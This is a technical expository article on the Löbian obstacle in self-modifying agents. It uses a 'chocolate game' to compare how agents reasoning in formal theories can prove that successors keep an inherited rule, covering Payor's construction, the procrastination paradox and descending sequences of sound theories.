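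For each observation, if the new suggester fails, the new agent takes the fallback action, so its choice is exactly as good as the fallback. If the suggester succeeds, T′ proves that the chosen action is at least as good as the fallback. The old agent must then conclude that the action *is* at least as good, which requires T to prove that T′ is right about such comparisons. If T′ is T, Löb's theorem leads to the absurd result that T proves every action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make that fallback the worst possible policy.

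In this model, the agent can't use this argument to justify even leaving itself unchanged, because Fallenstein and Soares treat that as rewriting itself into an identical agent. They concede that formal logic is not a realistic tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they think it is a natural one for reasoning about source code, at least when an agent wants very high confidence in some property of its successor.

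They also apply the result to Gödel machines, which they describe as suggester–verifier agents whose fallback is to continue as a Gödel machine. Such a machine cannot trust a successor that uses the same theory. It also can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing unmodified, because the proof would need an upper limit on how well it would do unmodified. The machine can't prove that its theory is consistent, and in an inconsistent theory every statement has a proof. It therefore can't rule out that its unmodified self would find a "proof" that leads it to the best possible policy.

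This doesn't rule out every rewrite a Gödel machine could make to itself. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the greatest possible reward. A short proof then shows that the machine should abandon a long set-up phase and start pressing. The new program doesn't have to make any decisions by proof, so the old one doesn't have to show that the new one's proofs are reliable. Schmidhuber also suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof search is worth the time the change takes. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if they are good, and a general proof of that runs into the same obstacle.

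Schmidhuber acknowledges that Gödel's theorems limit the machine. He adds that this should not worry us, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". That is not quite right here. People who believe that T is sound have a perfectly good reason to let Prover build its copy, and they can write the reason down as a proof in a stronger theory. Schmidhuber's own optimality theorem assumes from outside that the machine's axioms are consistent. (It really needs more, since a consistent theory can still have false theorems.)

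### A parent with a stronger theory

If T cannot prove that its own theorems are true, perhaps the parent should use a stronger theory than its child. Fallenstein and Soares describe the simplest way to do this, taken from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Let T₀ be an ordinary theory; they use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the axioms "for every number *k*, if Tₙ proves φ(*k*), then φ(*k*)", one for each formula φ. Each step adds more than the consistency axioms did in the earlier sequence for Myhill's machines, and the parent now has the stronger theory.

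In the chocolate game, let Proverₙ take the chocolate and accept Y if and only if Tₙ proves that Y is good. T₇ contains the axiom that if T₆ proves an agent good, then it is good. T₇ can therefore reproduce the earlier argument that a proof-seeking agent wins if its theory is sound, and prove that Prover₆ is good. So Prover₇ accepts Prover₆, which accepts Prover₅, and so on down to Prover₀. An agent that starts at T₇ can justify seven such rewrites. Prover₀ can still accept Solo or Copier, but no other member of its own family.

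A designer could start at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ instead, since the axioms have a short description however large the number is. But in Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent uses up one theory at every decision, even when it doesn't change its code. At one decision a second, a million theories would last less than twelve days. An enormous starting number would fix that, and it might be good enough for a machine with a limited working life.

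The restriction on successors would remain, however, because every parent has to reject its equals and accept only weaker successors. This weakening can matter for ordinary mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, and the player always wins in the end. Peano arithmetic proves this for hydras of any given height but not for all hydras at once. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic, T₁ does prove the general statement, so the last agent in the line can't prove a theorem that its parent could. Fallenstein and Soares don't find this solution very satisfactory.

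Combining all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … into one theory, T_ω, still allows only finitely many rewrites. T_ω proves that each Tₙ can be trusted, so a parent using T_ω can approve Proverₙ for any *n*. But it has to pick a particular *n*, and after that the line has at most *n* rewrites left.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) proves a general version of this limit. An agent "totally endorses" another if it knows that everything the other knows is true and knows programs that list what the other knows. Alexander ranks agents by the ordinals they know about, where ordinals are numbers that extend the counting numbers past infinity. If A totally endorses B, A can define an ordinal larger than every ordinal B recognises, so A ranks higher. Because every descending sequence of ordinals ends, no endless sequence of agents can exist in which each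 totally endorses the next, provided the agents know one basic fact about ordinals.

Alexander treats this as evidence against an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, because a designer would presumably know its creation's code and know that the creation's mathematics is true. The second assumption is doubtful, since parents and engineers regularly produce things they can't fully vouch for, and an agent could do the same unless its inheritance clause forbade it. Trusting all of a creation's mathematics is also a demanding condition, and a later section describes endless sequences of theories in which each trusts the next about a limited range of statements.

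### Knowing one's own code

By the recursion theorem, Prover can have its complete source code, so it can recognise that the proposed successor is itself. This knowledge is part of the difficulty in proving that the successor will obey, even though it seems to give Prover an advantage over a parent that judges an unfamiliar agent.

According to a theorem in *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020), a theory is untrue if it contains certain mild axioms and asserts both its own truth and exactly which program lists its theorems. The paper credits versions of this result to several earlier authors. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) gives a short proof of William Reinhardt's version. The proof assumes that a machine knows basic logic and arithmetic, and that everything it knows is true. It also assumes that the machine knows that everything it knows is true, and knows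 that program number *e* lists what it knows.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence φ that holds if and only if program *e* never lists φ.
2. Program *e* lists exactly what the machine knows. So φ holds if and only if the machine does not know φ.
3. If φ were false, the machine would know φ, and φ would be true. So φ is true.
4. The machine knows every premise used so far, so it can reason its way through steps 1 to 3. It therefore knows φ.
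5. By step 2, φ is false, which contradicts step 3.

A machine can know its own code without knowing that it is truthful, and vice versa. Timothy Carlson proved, as Reinhardt had conjectured, that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that *some* program lists its knowledge, without knowing which program. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) uses Kleene's recursion theorem to construct a truthful machine that knows its exact code but not that it is truthful.

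Like Alexander's machine, Prover has access to its own code but can't prove that its theory is sound. Carlson's kind of machine, which trusts itself but doesn't know its own code, wouldn't help in the chocolate game. The question there includes Y's code, and a parent that doesn't know its own code can't tell that Y is its equal. Its trust in itself therefore gives it no reason to accept Y.

*Self-referential theories* also proves that the theories in a family T₀, T₁, T₂, … can all be true while each states the exact code of every member, itself included, as long as each asserts the truth only of theories below it in an ordering with no endless descent. This is the descending arrangement again, and Alexander's proof works without removing any knowledge of code from the theories.

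### Permission without proof

An agent could still copy itself without a proof, as Thornley suggested. Let Twin be a program that takes the chocolate, and that accepts Y if Y is an exact copy of Twin or if T proves that Y is good. Twin is a winner if T is sound. Any line starting at Twin consists of copies of Twin, possibly followed by an agent that T proves good, and every agent from that one on takes the chocolate.

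So the objection is correct about what an agent can safely do. But T does not prove that Twin is good, since Twin accepts everything Prover accepts. Twin is allowed to build its copy but has no proof that the copy will obey, so it satisfies the behavioural reading of the clause and breaks the provability reading. The justification for this permission comes from the designer's own reasoning or from some stronger theory. It covers only what the designer put into the code, so Twin still rejects any equal whose text differs from its own.

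Copier has both permission and proof. T can prove Copier good without relying on T's own soundness, because Copier never accepts a successor on the basis of a proof. The difficulty arises for agents that are willing to accept unfamiliar successors and use proofs in T to determine which ones are good.

*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, a post on LessWrong, objects that an agent which acts on its reasoning must already believe that its logic is sound, even though it can't prove this. This belief is "metalogical", meaning that it is about the logic and not a theorem within it. The post argues that the same belief extends to other agents' proofs, and that this removes the obstacle.

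Whether believing that T is sound lets an agent approve its equal depends on how the agent uses the belief. If the belief just means acting on any proof in T, whoever found it, then Prover already has it and still rejects itself, because nobody can supply a proof in T that Prover is good. If the agent may also use the belief as a premise when it judges successors, it can conclude that Prover is good and accept it. But this agent is now reasoning in T plus the statement that T is sound. Its equals do the same, so to approve one of them it would need to believe that this larger theory is sound as well.

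## Rewriting the clause so that a parent can prove it

One can keep T as it is and change what the parent must prove about a successor, instead of giving the parent a stronger theory. Users of LessWrong and related forums have proposed several programs of this kind since 2012. All of them take the chocolate, so they differ only in the successors they accept.

### "If I win, you win"

cousin_it's *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017) argues that accepting a successor is much like cooperating with another program. In both cases an agent relies on something as complex as itself, which it can't fully understand. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Löb's theorem actually helps. Take two programs, each of which cooperates if and only if T proves that the other does. If T proves that both cooperate, then both do. T can verify this, so by Löb's theorem T proves that both cooperate, and they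 do.

The obvious way to carry this over is an agent, Hopeful, that accepts Y if and only if T proves "if Hopeful wins, then Y wins". Hopeful accepts its own copies, because "if Hopeful wins, then Hopeful wins" is logically true. It also accepts every program that T proves to be a winner. But *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* points out that it accepts all the losers too. To see why, let φ be the sentence "if Hopeful wins, then Rogue wins".

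1. If □φ, then Hopeful accepts Rogue, because that is what its code does.
2. If Hopeful accepts Rogue, then φ is true, because a winner accepts only winners.
3. T can prove both of these steps, so it proves "if □φ, then φ".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves φ, and Hopeful accepts Rogue.

The same argument works for any program in place of Rogue. T has not proved anything false. Hopeful loses, so the first half of "if Hopeful wins, then Rogue wins" is false, which makes the whole statement true. A commenter on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012) had suggested almost the same program five years earlier but withdrew it because they could not find a proof that it was safe.

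### Losing no sooner than the parent

cousin_it's repair is to compare the two programs generation by generation. Call a program safe for n steps if every line of at most n agents that starts with it consists of agents that take the chocolate. Let Stepper accept Y if and only if T proves "for every n, if Stepper is safe for n steps, then so is Y".

If T is sound, Stepper wins, by induction on n.

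1. Stepper takes the chocolate, so it is safe for one step.
2. Suppose Stepper is safe for n steps and accepts Y. T proves that Y is then safe for n steps too, and T is sound, so Y is safe for n steps.
3. Stepper therefore takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that are safe for n steps, which makes it safe for n + 1 steps.

Stepper accepts its own copies, since the condition is trivial when Y is Stepper. It also accepts any modified version that T proves to behave the same way, and every program that T proves good.

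The argument that ruined Hopeful falls one step short here. Let φ be Stepper's condition on some program Y. If □φ, then Stepper accepts Y, and so if Stepper is safe for n + 1 steps, Y is safe for n. But φ requires Y to be safe for *as many* steps as Stepper. This argument therefore doesn't let T prove □φ → φ, which Löb's theorem requires.

The steps have to be generations. One reader took them to be steps of computation and proposed a program that runs Stepper to completion and then refuses chocolate. On that reading, Stepper would accept the program, because it always takes longer than Stepper to do anything and so never loses sooner.

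T still doesn't prove that Stepper is good, because T can prove that Stepper accepts everything Prover accepts. The most Stepper can prove about its copy is that the copy is no closer to losing than Stepper itself. cousin_it finds this natural, since it means that the agent "doesn't move toward losing", but it is a weaker assurance than the provability reading requires.

### Accepting nothing the parent would refuse

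Wei Dai, another contributor to these forums, emailed cousin_it a different program, here called Limiter. Limiter accepts Y if and only if T proves that Y takes the chocolate and that Y accepts only programs that Limiter accepts.

If T is sound, every program that Limiter accepts takes the chocolate and accepts only programs on Limiter's list. Limiter and the programs it accepts therefore form a self-supporting set, and all of them are good. This time the proof needs no induction. Limiter accepts its own copies because a copy accepts exactly what Limiter does.

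Less obviously, Limiter also accepts Copier. Let φ be the sentence "Copier takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that Limiter accepts". Copier accepts only itself, so φ is true if Limiter accepts Copier, and Limiter accepts Copier if □φ. So T proves "if □φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, T then proves φ, so Limiter accepts Copier. A comment on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* makes the same observation about an earlier version of Wei Dai's program.

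cousin_it reported finding a program that Stepper accepts and Limiter doesn't, and left it as a puzzle. Here is one answer, which uses the provability oracle that the original game allows. Recall the agents Wₚ, each of which wins exactly when the program p runs for ever. Let Y take the chocolate and accept Wₚ exactly when p runs for ever, which the oracle can determine. T proves that Y is good, so Stepper accepts it. But Limiter accepts Wₚ only if T, perhaps with the added assumption that T is consistent, proves that p runs for ever. For some programs p there is no such proof. So Y accepts agents that Limiter rejects, and Limiter rejects Y.

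### Putting the proof inside the rule

Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* changes the definition of goodness instead. The parent no longer has to show in advance that all its future proofs are trustworthy. It only has to show that whenever it accepts a successor, there will at that time be a proof that the successor carries the rule. The new property, G, satisfies this equation:

G(x) if and only if x takes the chocolate, and □G(y) holds for every y that x accepts.

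The behavioural equation is the same except for the □. Now let Nester be the agent that accepts Y if and only if □G(Y). To find out whether G(Nester) holds, put Nester into the equation:

G(Nester) if and only if Nester takes the chocolate, and □G(y) holds for every y such that □G(y).

The right-hand side is trivially true, and T can prove it. So T proves G(Nester), and Nester accepts its own copies.

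Payor credits the idea to a forum user called Giles, who outlined it in a comment on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. That post uses a different game, in which a player sees a program and may take the winnings, self-destruct, or double the score and let the program make the next move. Giles called a program "quasi-safe" if it does not self-destruct at once, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that it doesn't after one step, PA proves that PA proves that it doesn't after two steps, and so on. G expresses this endless list in one equation. A program that accepts only provably quasi-safe programs should then be quasi-safe itself. Giles asked whether to write this up or whether the idea was "obviously confused".

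### Why there is such a property

G appears in its own definition, so one has to check that it exists. Because □G(y) is a statement about the code number of the sentence G(y), a version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a variable gives a formula G(x) for which T proves the equation. The lemma doesn't help in the same way with the behavioural equation, whose right-hand side requires G(y) to be true instead of provable. Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic can express truth for all sentences of arithmetic. This is why Payor had to define "good" by chains of successors but could define G directly.

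A theorem of modal logic often lets us calculate what such self-referring sentences are equivalent to. The logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, contains the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not", the facts about □ used in the proof of Löb's theorem, and Löb's theorem itself.

**Modal fixed-point theorem.** Let A(p) be a formula in which every occurrence of p is inside a □. Then there is a formula B, which does not contain p, such that GL proves "B if and only if A(B)".

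Dick de Jongh had unpublished proofs by 1974, according to *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024), and Giovanni Sambin found the theorem independently. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* calculates B by giving each sentence a truth value at stages 0, 1, 2 and so on. □φ is true at a stage if φ was true at every earlier stage. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every □φ is true there.

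Gödel's sentence p holds if and only if p is not provable. At stage 0, □p is true, so p is false. At stage 1, □p is false because p was false at stage 0, so p is true. It stays true at every later stage. The sentence "0 = 1 is not provable" has the same value as p at every stage, so p is equivalent to the statement that T is consistent.

Since p occurs only inside □, its value at each stage depends only on earlier stages, so the calculation never requires choosing a value. By contrast, the equation "p if and only if p" would leave the value open at every stage.

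Even negated clauses become harmless. "Obey B, and build only agents that lack this rule" had no solution for Copier. Change it to "obey B, and build only agents that can't be proved to carry this rule", and Copier carries the rule if and only if it can't be proved to. That is Gödel's sentence again, so Copier carries the rule as long as T is consistent. (T, of course, can't prove this.)

The theorem has a limit that matters here because G concerns all programs at once. Arbital and *On the Provability Logic of HA* (2022) describe versions for several equations together, which cover any finite family of agents whose acceptances are fixed. But *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics* (Iwata and Kurahashi, 2019) recounts Franco Montagna's proof that the theorem fails once the logic can express "for every". Craig Smoryński later found a simpler counterexample, the formula "for every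 u, it is provable that if p, then u has property P". An explicit solution B in the modal language is then no longer guaranteed, but the diagonal lemma still provides G as a formula of arithmetic.

### Only one solution

The behavioural equation had four solutions on a small family of agents, whereas Payor's equation has only one, up to provable equivalence. Suppose T proves it for two formulas G and H, and let E be the sentence "for every x, G(x) if and only if H(x)".

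1. Assume □E. Then for every y, T proves that G(y) and H(y) are equivalent, so □G(y) holds if and only if □H(y) does.
2. The equations for G and H then have the same right-hand side for every x. So G(x) holds if and only if H(x) does, which is E.
3. T can carry out steps 1 and 2, so it proves "if □E, then E".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves E.

For single modal formulas, *Lewisian Fixed Points I* (2019) credits this uniqueness result to de Jongh, Sambin and Claudio Bernardi. The table compares the two equations for the earlier family of agents.

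| Agent | Without □ | With □ |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | carries the rule | carries the rule |
| Rogue | does not | does not |
| Copier | either | carries the rule |
| The Heirs | all or none | all carry the rule |
| Lax | does not | does not, if T is consistent |

For Copier, the equation becomes "G(Copier) if and only if □G(Copier)". Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable, and Löb's theorem shows that it is. For the Heirs, the theorem applies to the single sentence "G holds for every Heir". So for this family, the □ picks out the greatest solution, which is the one designers want, and they don't have to specify it separately.

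Lax accepts only Rogue, so G(Lax) holds if and only if □G(Rogue). T can prove that G(Rogue) is false, so □G(Rogue) would mean that T is inconsistent. So if T is consistent, Lax doesn't carry the rule, but T can't prove that it doesn't.

Uniqueness also means that engineers who agree on T and on the equation can write their agents separately, and the agents will accept each other. Under textual rules, agents built separately to the same rule could fail to recognise each other. A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* expected the same problem here, arguing that equations of this kind usually have infinitely many solutions, so Nester would trust exact copies but not versions built on another choice of G. The commenter withdrew the objection after seeing that Löb's theorem makes all the versions provably equivalent.

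It also shows that Limiter and Nester accept exactly the same programs. Let L(x) be the sentence "x takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that Limiter accepts". Limiter accepts y exactly when □L(y), so L(x) holds if and only if x takes the chocolate and □L(y) holds for every y that x accepts. This is Payor's equation with L in place of G. By uniqueness, T proves that L and G are equivalent, and the result follows. *How to cheat Löb's theorem my second try* (2012) had raised this possibility, remarking that a version of Wei Dai's program "might be equivalent to Giles' idea".

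### What Nester accepts

Suppose from here on that successors are ordinary programs without an oracle. When such a program accepts y, it does so after a finite run, which T can check. Payor shows that Nester then accepts everything Prover accepts. Let C be the sentence "for every x, if it is provable that x is good, then □G(x)".

1. Assume □C, and suppose T proves that x is good. Then T proves that x takes the chocolate.
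2. If x accepts y, T can prove that it does, and good agents accept only good agents, so T proves that y is good.
3. T can itself carry out step 2. It also proves C, by assumption, so it proves that □G(y) holds for every y that x accepts. With step 1, this gives □G(x).
4. So T proves "if □C, then C", and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

(Step 2 fails for the program that used an oracle to accept Wₚ. Prover accepts that one, and Nester, like Limiter, does not.)

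C also implies that Nester accepts Prover, because C amounts to the statement that □G(y) holds for every y that Prover accepts. Prover does not accept Nester. Nester also accepts Twin, the agent that builds its own copies without proof, and any program that takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only after finding a proof in T that G holds for it. The program may be written in another language, search in a different order or give up after a million steps. This is a considerable improvement on Prover, which could accept none of its equals.

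Nester refuses, for example, a successor called Doubler that looks for a proof that a proof exists. Doubler accepts Y if and only if T proves □G(Y). To accept Doubler, Nester would need a proof that □□G(y) implies □G(y) for every y. When y is Rogue, □G(y) means that T is inconsistent. T would then have to prove "if it is provable that T is inconsistent, then T is inconsistent", and by Löb's theorem it would prove its own inconsistency, which a sound theory doesn't do.

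Yet if T is sound, a proof exists whenever T proves that one does. Doubler therefore accepts exactly the same programs as Nester, but Nester still rejects Doubler. Payor takes this example to show that the agent still cannot trust its own theory.

### From G to good

T proves that G holds for Nester, but not that Nester wins the chocolate game. To show that Nester wins, take any line x, x₁, x₂, … in which G(x) holds. Then x takes the chocolate, and □G(x₁) holds. If T is sound, G(x₁) is true, so x₁ takes the chocolate and □G(x₂) holds, and so on. Each generation requires another use of T's soundness, which T can't prove. A designer who believes that T is sound can make a single argument that covers every generation.

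Consistency alone is not enough. Let T be Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new axiom is false, but T is still consistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. T proves its own inconsistency, so it proves G(Lax). Nester accepts Lax, Lax accepts Rogue, and the third generation refuses chocolate, even though T proves that G holds for Nester.

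The repair therefore changes what the parent has to prove but does not remove the Löbian obstacle. The original clause required Prover to show that its successor would behave, whereas the new one requires Nester to show that its successor will demand the right kind of proof. That seems acceptable for a designer who was going to rely on T's soundness anyway. It is less attractive to anyone who hoped the agent could establish for itself that the agents descended from it would behave.

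### Is this only copying in disguise?

Payor wonders whether the change is a hack that achieves some kind of quining. The equivalence with Limiter gives some support to this doubt, because Limiter's test mentions Limiter by name, and its acceptance of itself looks like a special exception for its own code. But G names no program, and Nester accepts programs that share none of its text, so if Nester copies anything, it copies a standard of proof.

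In the 2012 discussion, Yudkowsky objected that the quining approaches he and Herreshoff had considered all treated "modify self" differently from "do something in the environment". An agent that assembled a copy of itself from transistors would not give that copy the special treatment reserved for self-modification. Nester is open to a similar objection, because it relies on the game's separate question about successors. Payor admits that the extra □ works only because it can go immediately before a point where the successor searches for proofs, and calls the result brittle. An agent that built things by acting on the world would have no such place to put the extra □.

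Others in that discussion disagreed about whether quining solutions work only when a parent can compute everything its child will do. One commenter described a version of the game in which each program arrives encrypted. The key takes longer to compute in later rounds, and each program gets only enough time for its own round, so the first program can't work out what most of its successors will do. The quining solution still applies once it includes a decryption step.

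A harder complaint to answer about Wei Dai's approach is that a successor is supposed to be better than its parent but is never allowed to do anything the parent wouldn't. In the chocolate game this restriction covers only the choice of further successors, so a descendant could be a far better planner or chess player. The restriction also applies to Nester, because Nester and Limiter accept the same programs. Suppose someone proposes a version of Nester that reasons in T plus the axiom that T is consistent. This version can prove that certain programs run for ever when T can't, so it would accept some agents Wₚ that Nester rejects, and Nester therefore rejects it. Nester's descendants can become faster and more skilful, but none will ever accept a successor that Nester would have rejected.

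## Endless lines: why prohibitions can be passed on and duties get postponed

A parent can trust its child's proofs if the parent's theory is stronger, but the tower of theories described earlier ends at T₀. An endless line of agents would need an endless sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, …, now numbered upward along the line, in which agent n reasons in Tₙ and each theory trusts the next. "T trusts U" means that, for every formula φ, T proves "for every number k, if U proves φ(k), then φ(k)".

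### Theories defined by their successors

The obvious definition of Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" for each φ. T₀ is then defined in terms of T₁, T₁ in terms of T₂, and so on. As with the phrase "this same rule", it is unclear at first whether this defines anything.

Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof that Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein found in December 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The proof covers any family of theories that consist of Peano arithmetic plus extra axioms, where a computer can list the axioms and the axioms may mention what any member of the family proves. Exactly one family fits such a definition, if theories with the same theorems count as the same.

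A version of the diagonal lemma defines all the theories at once, which shows that at least one family fits. Löb's theorem shows that only one does, much as it did for Payor's property G. Suppose U₀, U₁, … and V₀, V₁, … both fit, and assume that Peano arithmetic proves that Uₙ and Vₙ have the same theorems for every n. Each Uₙ and Vₙ contains Peano arithmetic, so it proves this too, and "Uₘ proves φ" and "Vₘ proves φ" are interchangeable within it. The axioms of Uₙ and Vₙ differ only in such phrases, so each theory proves the other's axioms. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves the equivalence without the assumption.

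Stiennon remarks that ordinary induction would be enough if each theory mentioned only theories below it in an ordering with no endless descent. The theorem is interesting because it needs no such ordering.

Unfortunately, it also shows that the obvious definition is useless. If every theory in the sequence is inconsistent, each one proves every φ, and Peano arithmetic can verify this. Adding the axioms "if that theory proves φ, then φ" therefore makes every φ provable. So the inconsistent sequence fits the definition, and since only one sequence fits, it is the one we have defined.

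Löb's theorem follows from uniqueness in much the same way. Suppose U proves "if U proves φ, then φ". Then U fits the equation "T consists of the axioms of U, plus 'if T proves φ, then φ'". So does U with φ added as an axiom. Only one theory fits, so the two are the same and U already proves φ.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a consistent sequence by attaching a condition to each axiom. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The axioms of Tₙ begin "if ψ(n), then …". If ZFC is consistent, Peano arithmetic can confirm ψ(n) by calculation for any particular n, so Tₙ still trusts Tₙ₊₁. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that ψ(n) holds for all n. As far as these theories can prove, the trust might stop at some very large number, and a sequence in which trust stops doesn't lead to a contradiction. The sequence is therefore consistent, but its theories still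 prove false statements.

### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose goal is that a certain button get pressed, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. Suppose it reasons that if it doesn't press now, then at the next step it will either press or have found an argument that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so there is no need to press it now. The agent repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button.

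This is called the procrastination paradox, after people who are always about to start work. The reasoning is like an induction with no base case. It depends little on formal logic and requires only enough trust in what the agent will conclude later. Different formal versions of the paradox have revealed faults in two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle.

In a line of agents with a sequence of theories, the story becomes a proof. Let agent n press the button unless Tₙ proves "some agent after n presses the button". (Give the agents a provability oracle, so that they always reach a decision.)

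1. By the code of agent n + 1, either it presses, or Tₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after n + 1 presses. Tₙ can prove this.
2. In the second case, some agent after n + 1 really does press, because Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁.
3. So Tₙ proves that some agent after n presses.
4. Agent n therefore doesn't press. This holds for every n, so nobody presses.

Every theory in the sequence therefore proves a false statement. The argument assumes only that a computer can list the sequence, that each theory contains Peano arithmetic, and that each trusts the next. Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong stated the general result that if each theory in an endless sequence fully trusts the next, the theories have only nonstandard models.

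A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The standard model of arithmetic contains only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, while a nonstandard model also contains elements that come after all of them. The button example requires these extra elements. Tₙ proves that some later agent presses the button. But for each ordinary number m, Tₙ also proves that agent m does not, because Tₘ contains a proof that excuses agent m from pressing and Tₙ can check that proof. Any model of Tₙ must therefore contain an agent that presses the button and has a number greater than every ordinary number, though no such agent exists in an actual line.

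An agent that reasons in plain ZFC can't prove that its later self will be right, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and warn that any method of overcoming the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### Trust that covers only prohibitions

A sequence of sound theories is possible if each trusts the next about fewer statements. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes one that came out of work with Paul Christiano. It keeps the condition ψ(n) but replaces all the trust axioms with a single weaker one:

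Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

To show that these theories are consistent, we begin inside ZFC.

1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in it. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of Tₙ has no effect and Tₙ amounts to Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ amounts to Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on up to T₀. ZFC can prove that all the theories in this finite tower are consistent.
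2. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".
3. Now step outside ZFC. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent. So T₀ is consistent if ZFC is.
4. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove that it is inconsistent as well as that it is consistent. So if Tₙ is consistent, Tₙ₊₁ is too.

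All the extra axioms are therefore true, which makes the theories sound.

Each theory can also trust the next about any statement of the form "at no step does ψ fail". Here ψ can be any condition, not just the one about ZFC, that a computation that always ends can check at any given step. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves such a statement but ψ fails at some step. Peano arithmetic can check that step, so Tₙ₊₁ also proves that ψ fails there, which makes it inconsistent. But Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. This argument can be formalized in Tₙ, so Tₙ proves that the statement is true if Tₙ₊₁ proves it. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", assuming that a bounded computation can settle whether the world still exists at time t.

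An inheritance clause whose base rule is a prohibition can use this sequence. In the chocolate game, we need to change "says yes" to "says yes within a million steps of computation", because no finite check can show that a program runs for ever. An agent Y is promptly good if every agent in every finite line starting at Y says yes within that limit. Let Wardenₙ say yes to chocolate at once, and accept Y if and only if Tₙ proves that Y is promptly good.

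Tₙ can prove that Wardenₙ₊₁ is promptly good. Wardenₙ₊₁ takes the chocolate at once, and it accepts Y only if Tₙ₊₁ proves that Y is promptly good. The statement "Y is promptly good" has the permitted form, so Tₙ can conclude that it is true. Wardenₙ therefore accepts Wardenₙ₊₁, which accepts Wardenₙ₊₂, and so on without end. Each parent has a proof in a sound theory that its successor and all that successor's descendants will obey.

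A Warden still refuses exact copies of itself, because no theory in the sequence can prove its own consistency. Each successor's theory is also weaker than its parent's, but only slightly. Logicians measure the strength of theories with ordinals, and along this sequence the ordinal never rises. Ordinals can't keep falling for ever, so it eventually stops changing. Fallenstein conjectures that all the theories have the same ordinal as Peano arithmetic.

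This limited trust doesn't extend to statements like "somebody eventually presses the button". A consistent theory can prove false statements of that kind. For example, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction, although no number does. If Tₙ can prove only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can't prove that Tₙ₊₁ avoids such errors. An agent in this sequence therefore can't use its successor's proof that someone will press the button as a reason to leave the button alone.

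An endless line of agents can pass on "never do X" in this way, but not "see that Y is eventually done". Any violation of a prohibition happens at a definite step, but if every agent neglects an open-ended duty, there is no step at which the duty has definitely failed, because a later agent might still act. The greatest solution of the clause was the right reading for prohibitions, but it is the wrong one for duties. Suppose the duty is to eventually press a button. An agent carries the duty if it presses the button or if its successor carries the duty, and the greatest solution of that equation includes endless lines in which no agent presses it.

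### Deadlines and discounting

A deadline turns a duty into a prohibition. "Press the button by step 1,000" means "don't let step 1,000 pass with the button unpressed", which a computation can check. The deadline also supplies the first case that the agent's induction lacked. The agent at step 1,000 can't prove that anyone else will press the button in time, because no later agent can meet the deadline, so it presses the button itself. A deadline does the same for recurring duties, so "answer every request eventually" becomes "never let a request go unanswered for more than an hour".

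The designer has to choose the deadline in advance, perhaps before anyone knows how long the task should take. A deadline also gives an agent no reason to act early, so the button may stay unpressed until the last permitted moment.

Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, deals with the second drawback. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that compares a proposed action a with a fallback action f. Let uₜ(a) be the reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent expects at step t if it takes a, and let γₜ be the weight of step t. The weights must have a finite total. The agent takes a only if it can prove

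γ₀u₀(a) + γ₁u₁(a) + … ≥ γ₀u₀(f) + γ₁u₁(f) + …

Although both sides are infinite sums, the inequality is equivalent to the following statement: for all numbers M and N, the weighted reward from a up to step M, plus all the weight that remains after step M, is at least the weighted reward from f up to step N. The remaining weight is the total minus the weights used so far, and it is the most that later steps could add. We can therefore check each case with a finite calculation, provided the weights and rewards are computable fractions. A single failed case would refute the inequality, so the whole statement has the permitted form.

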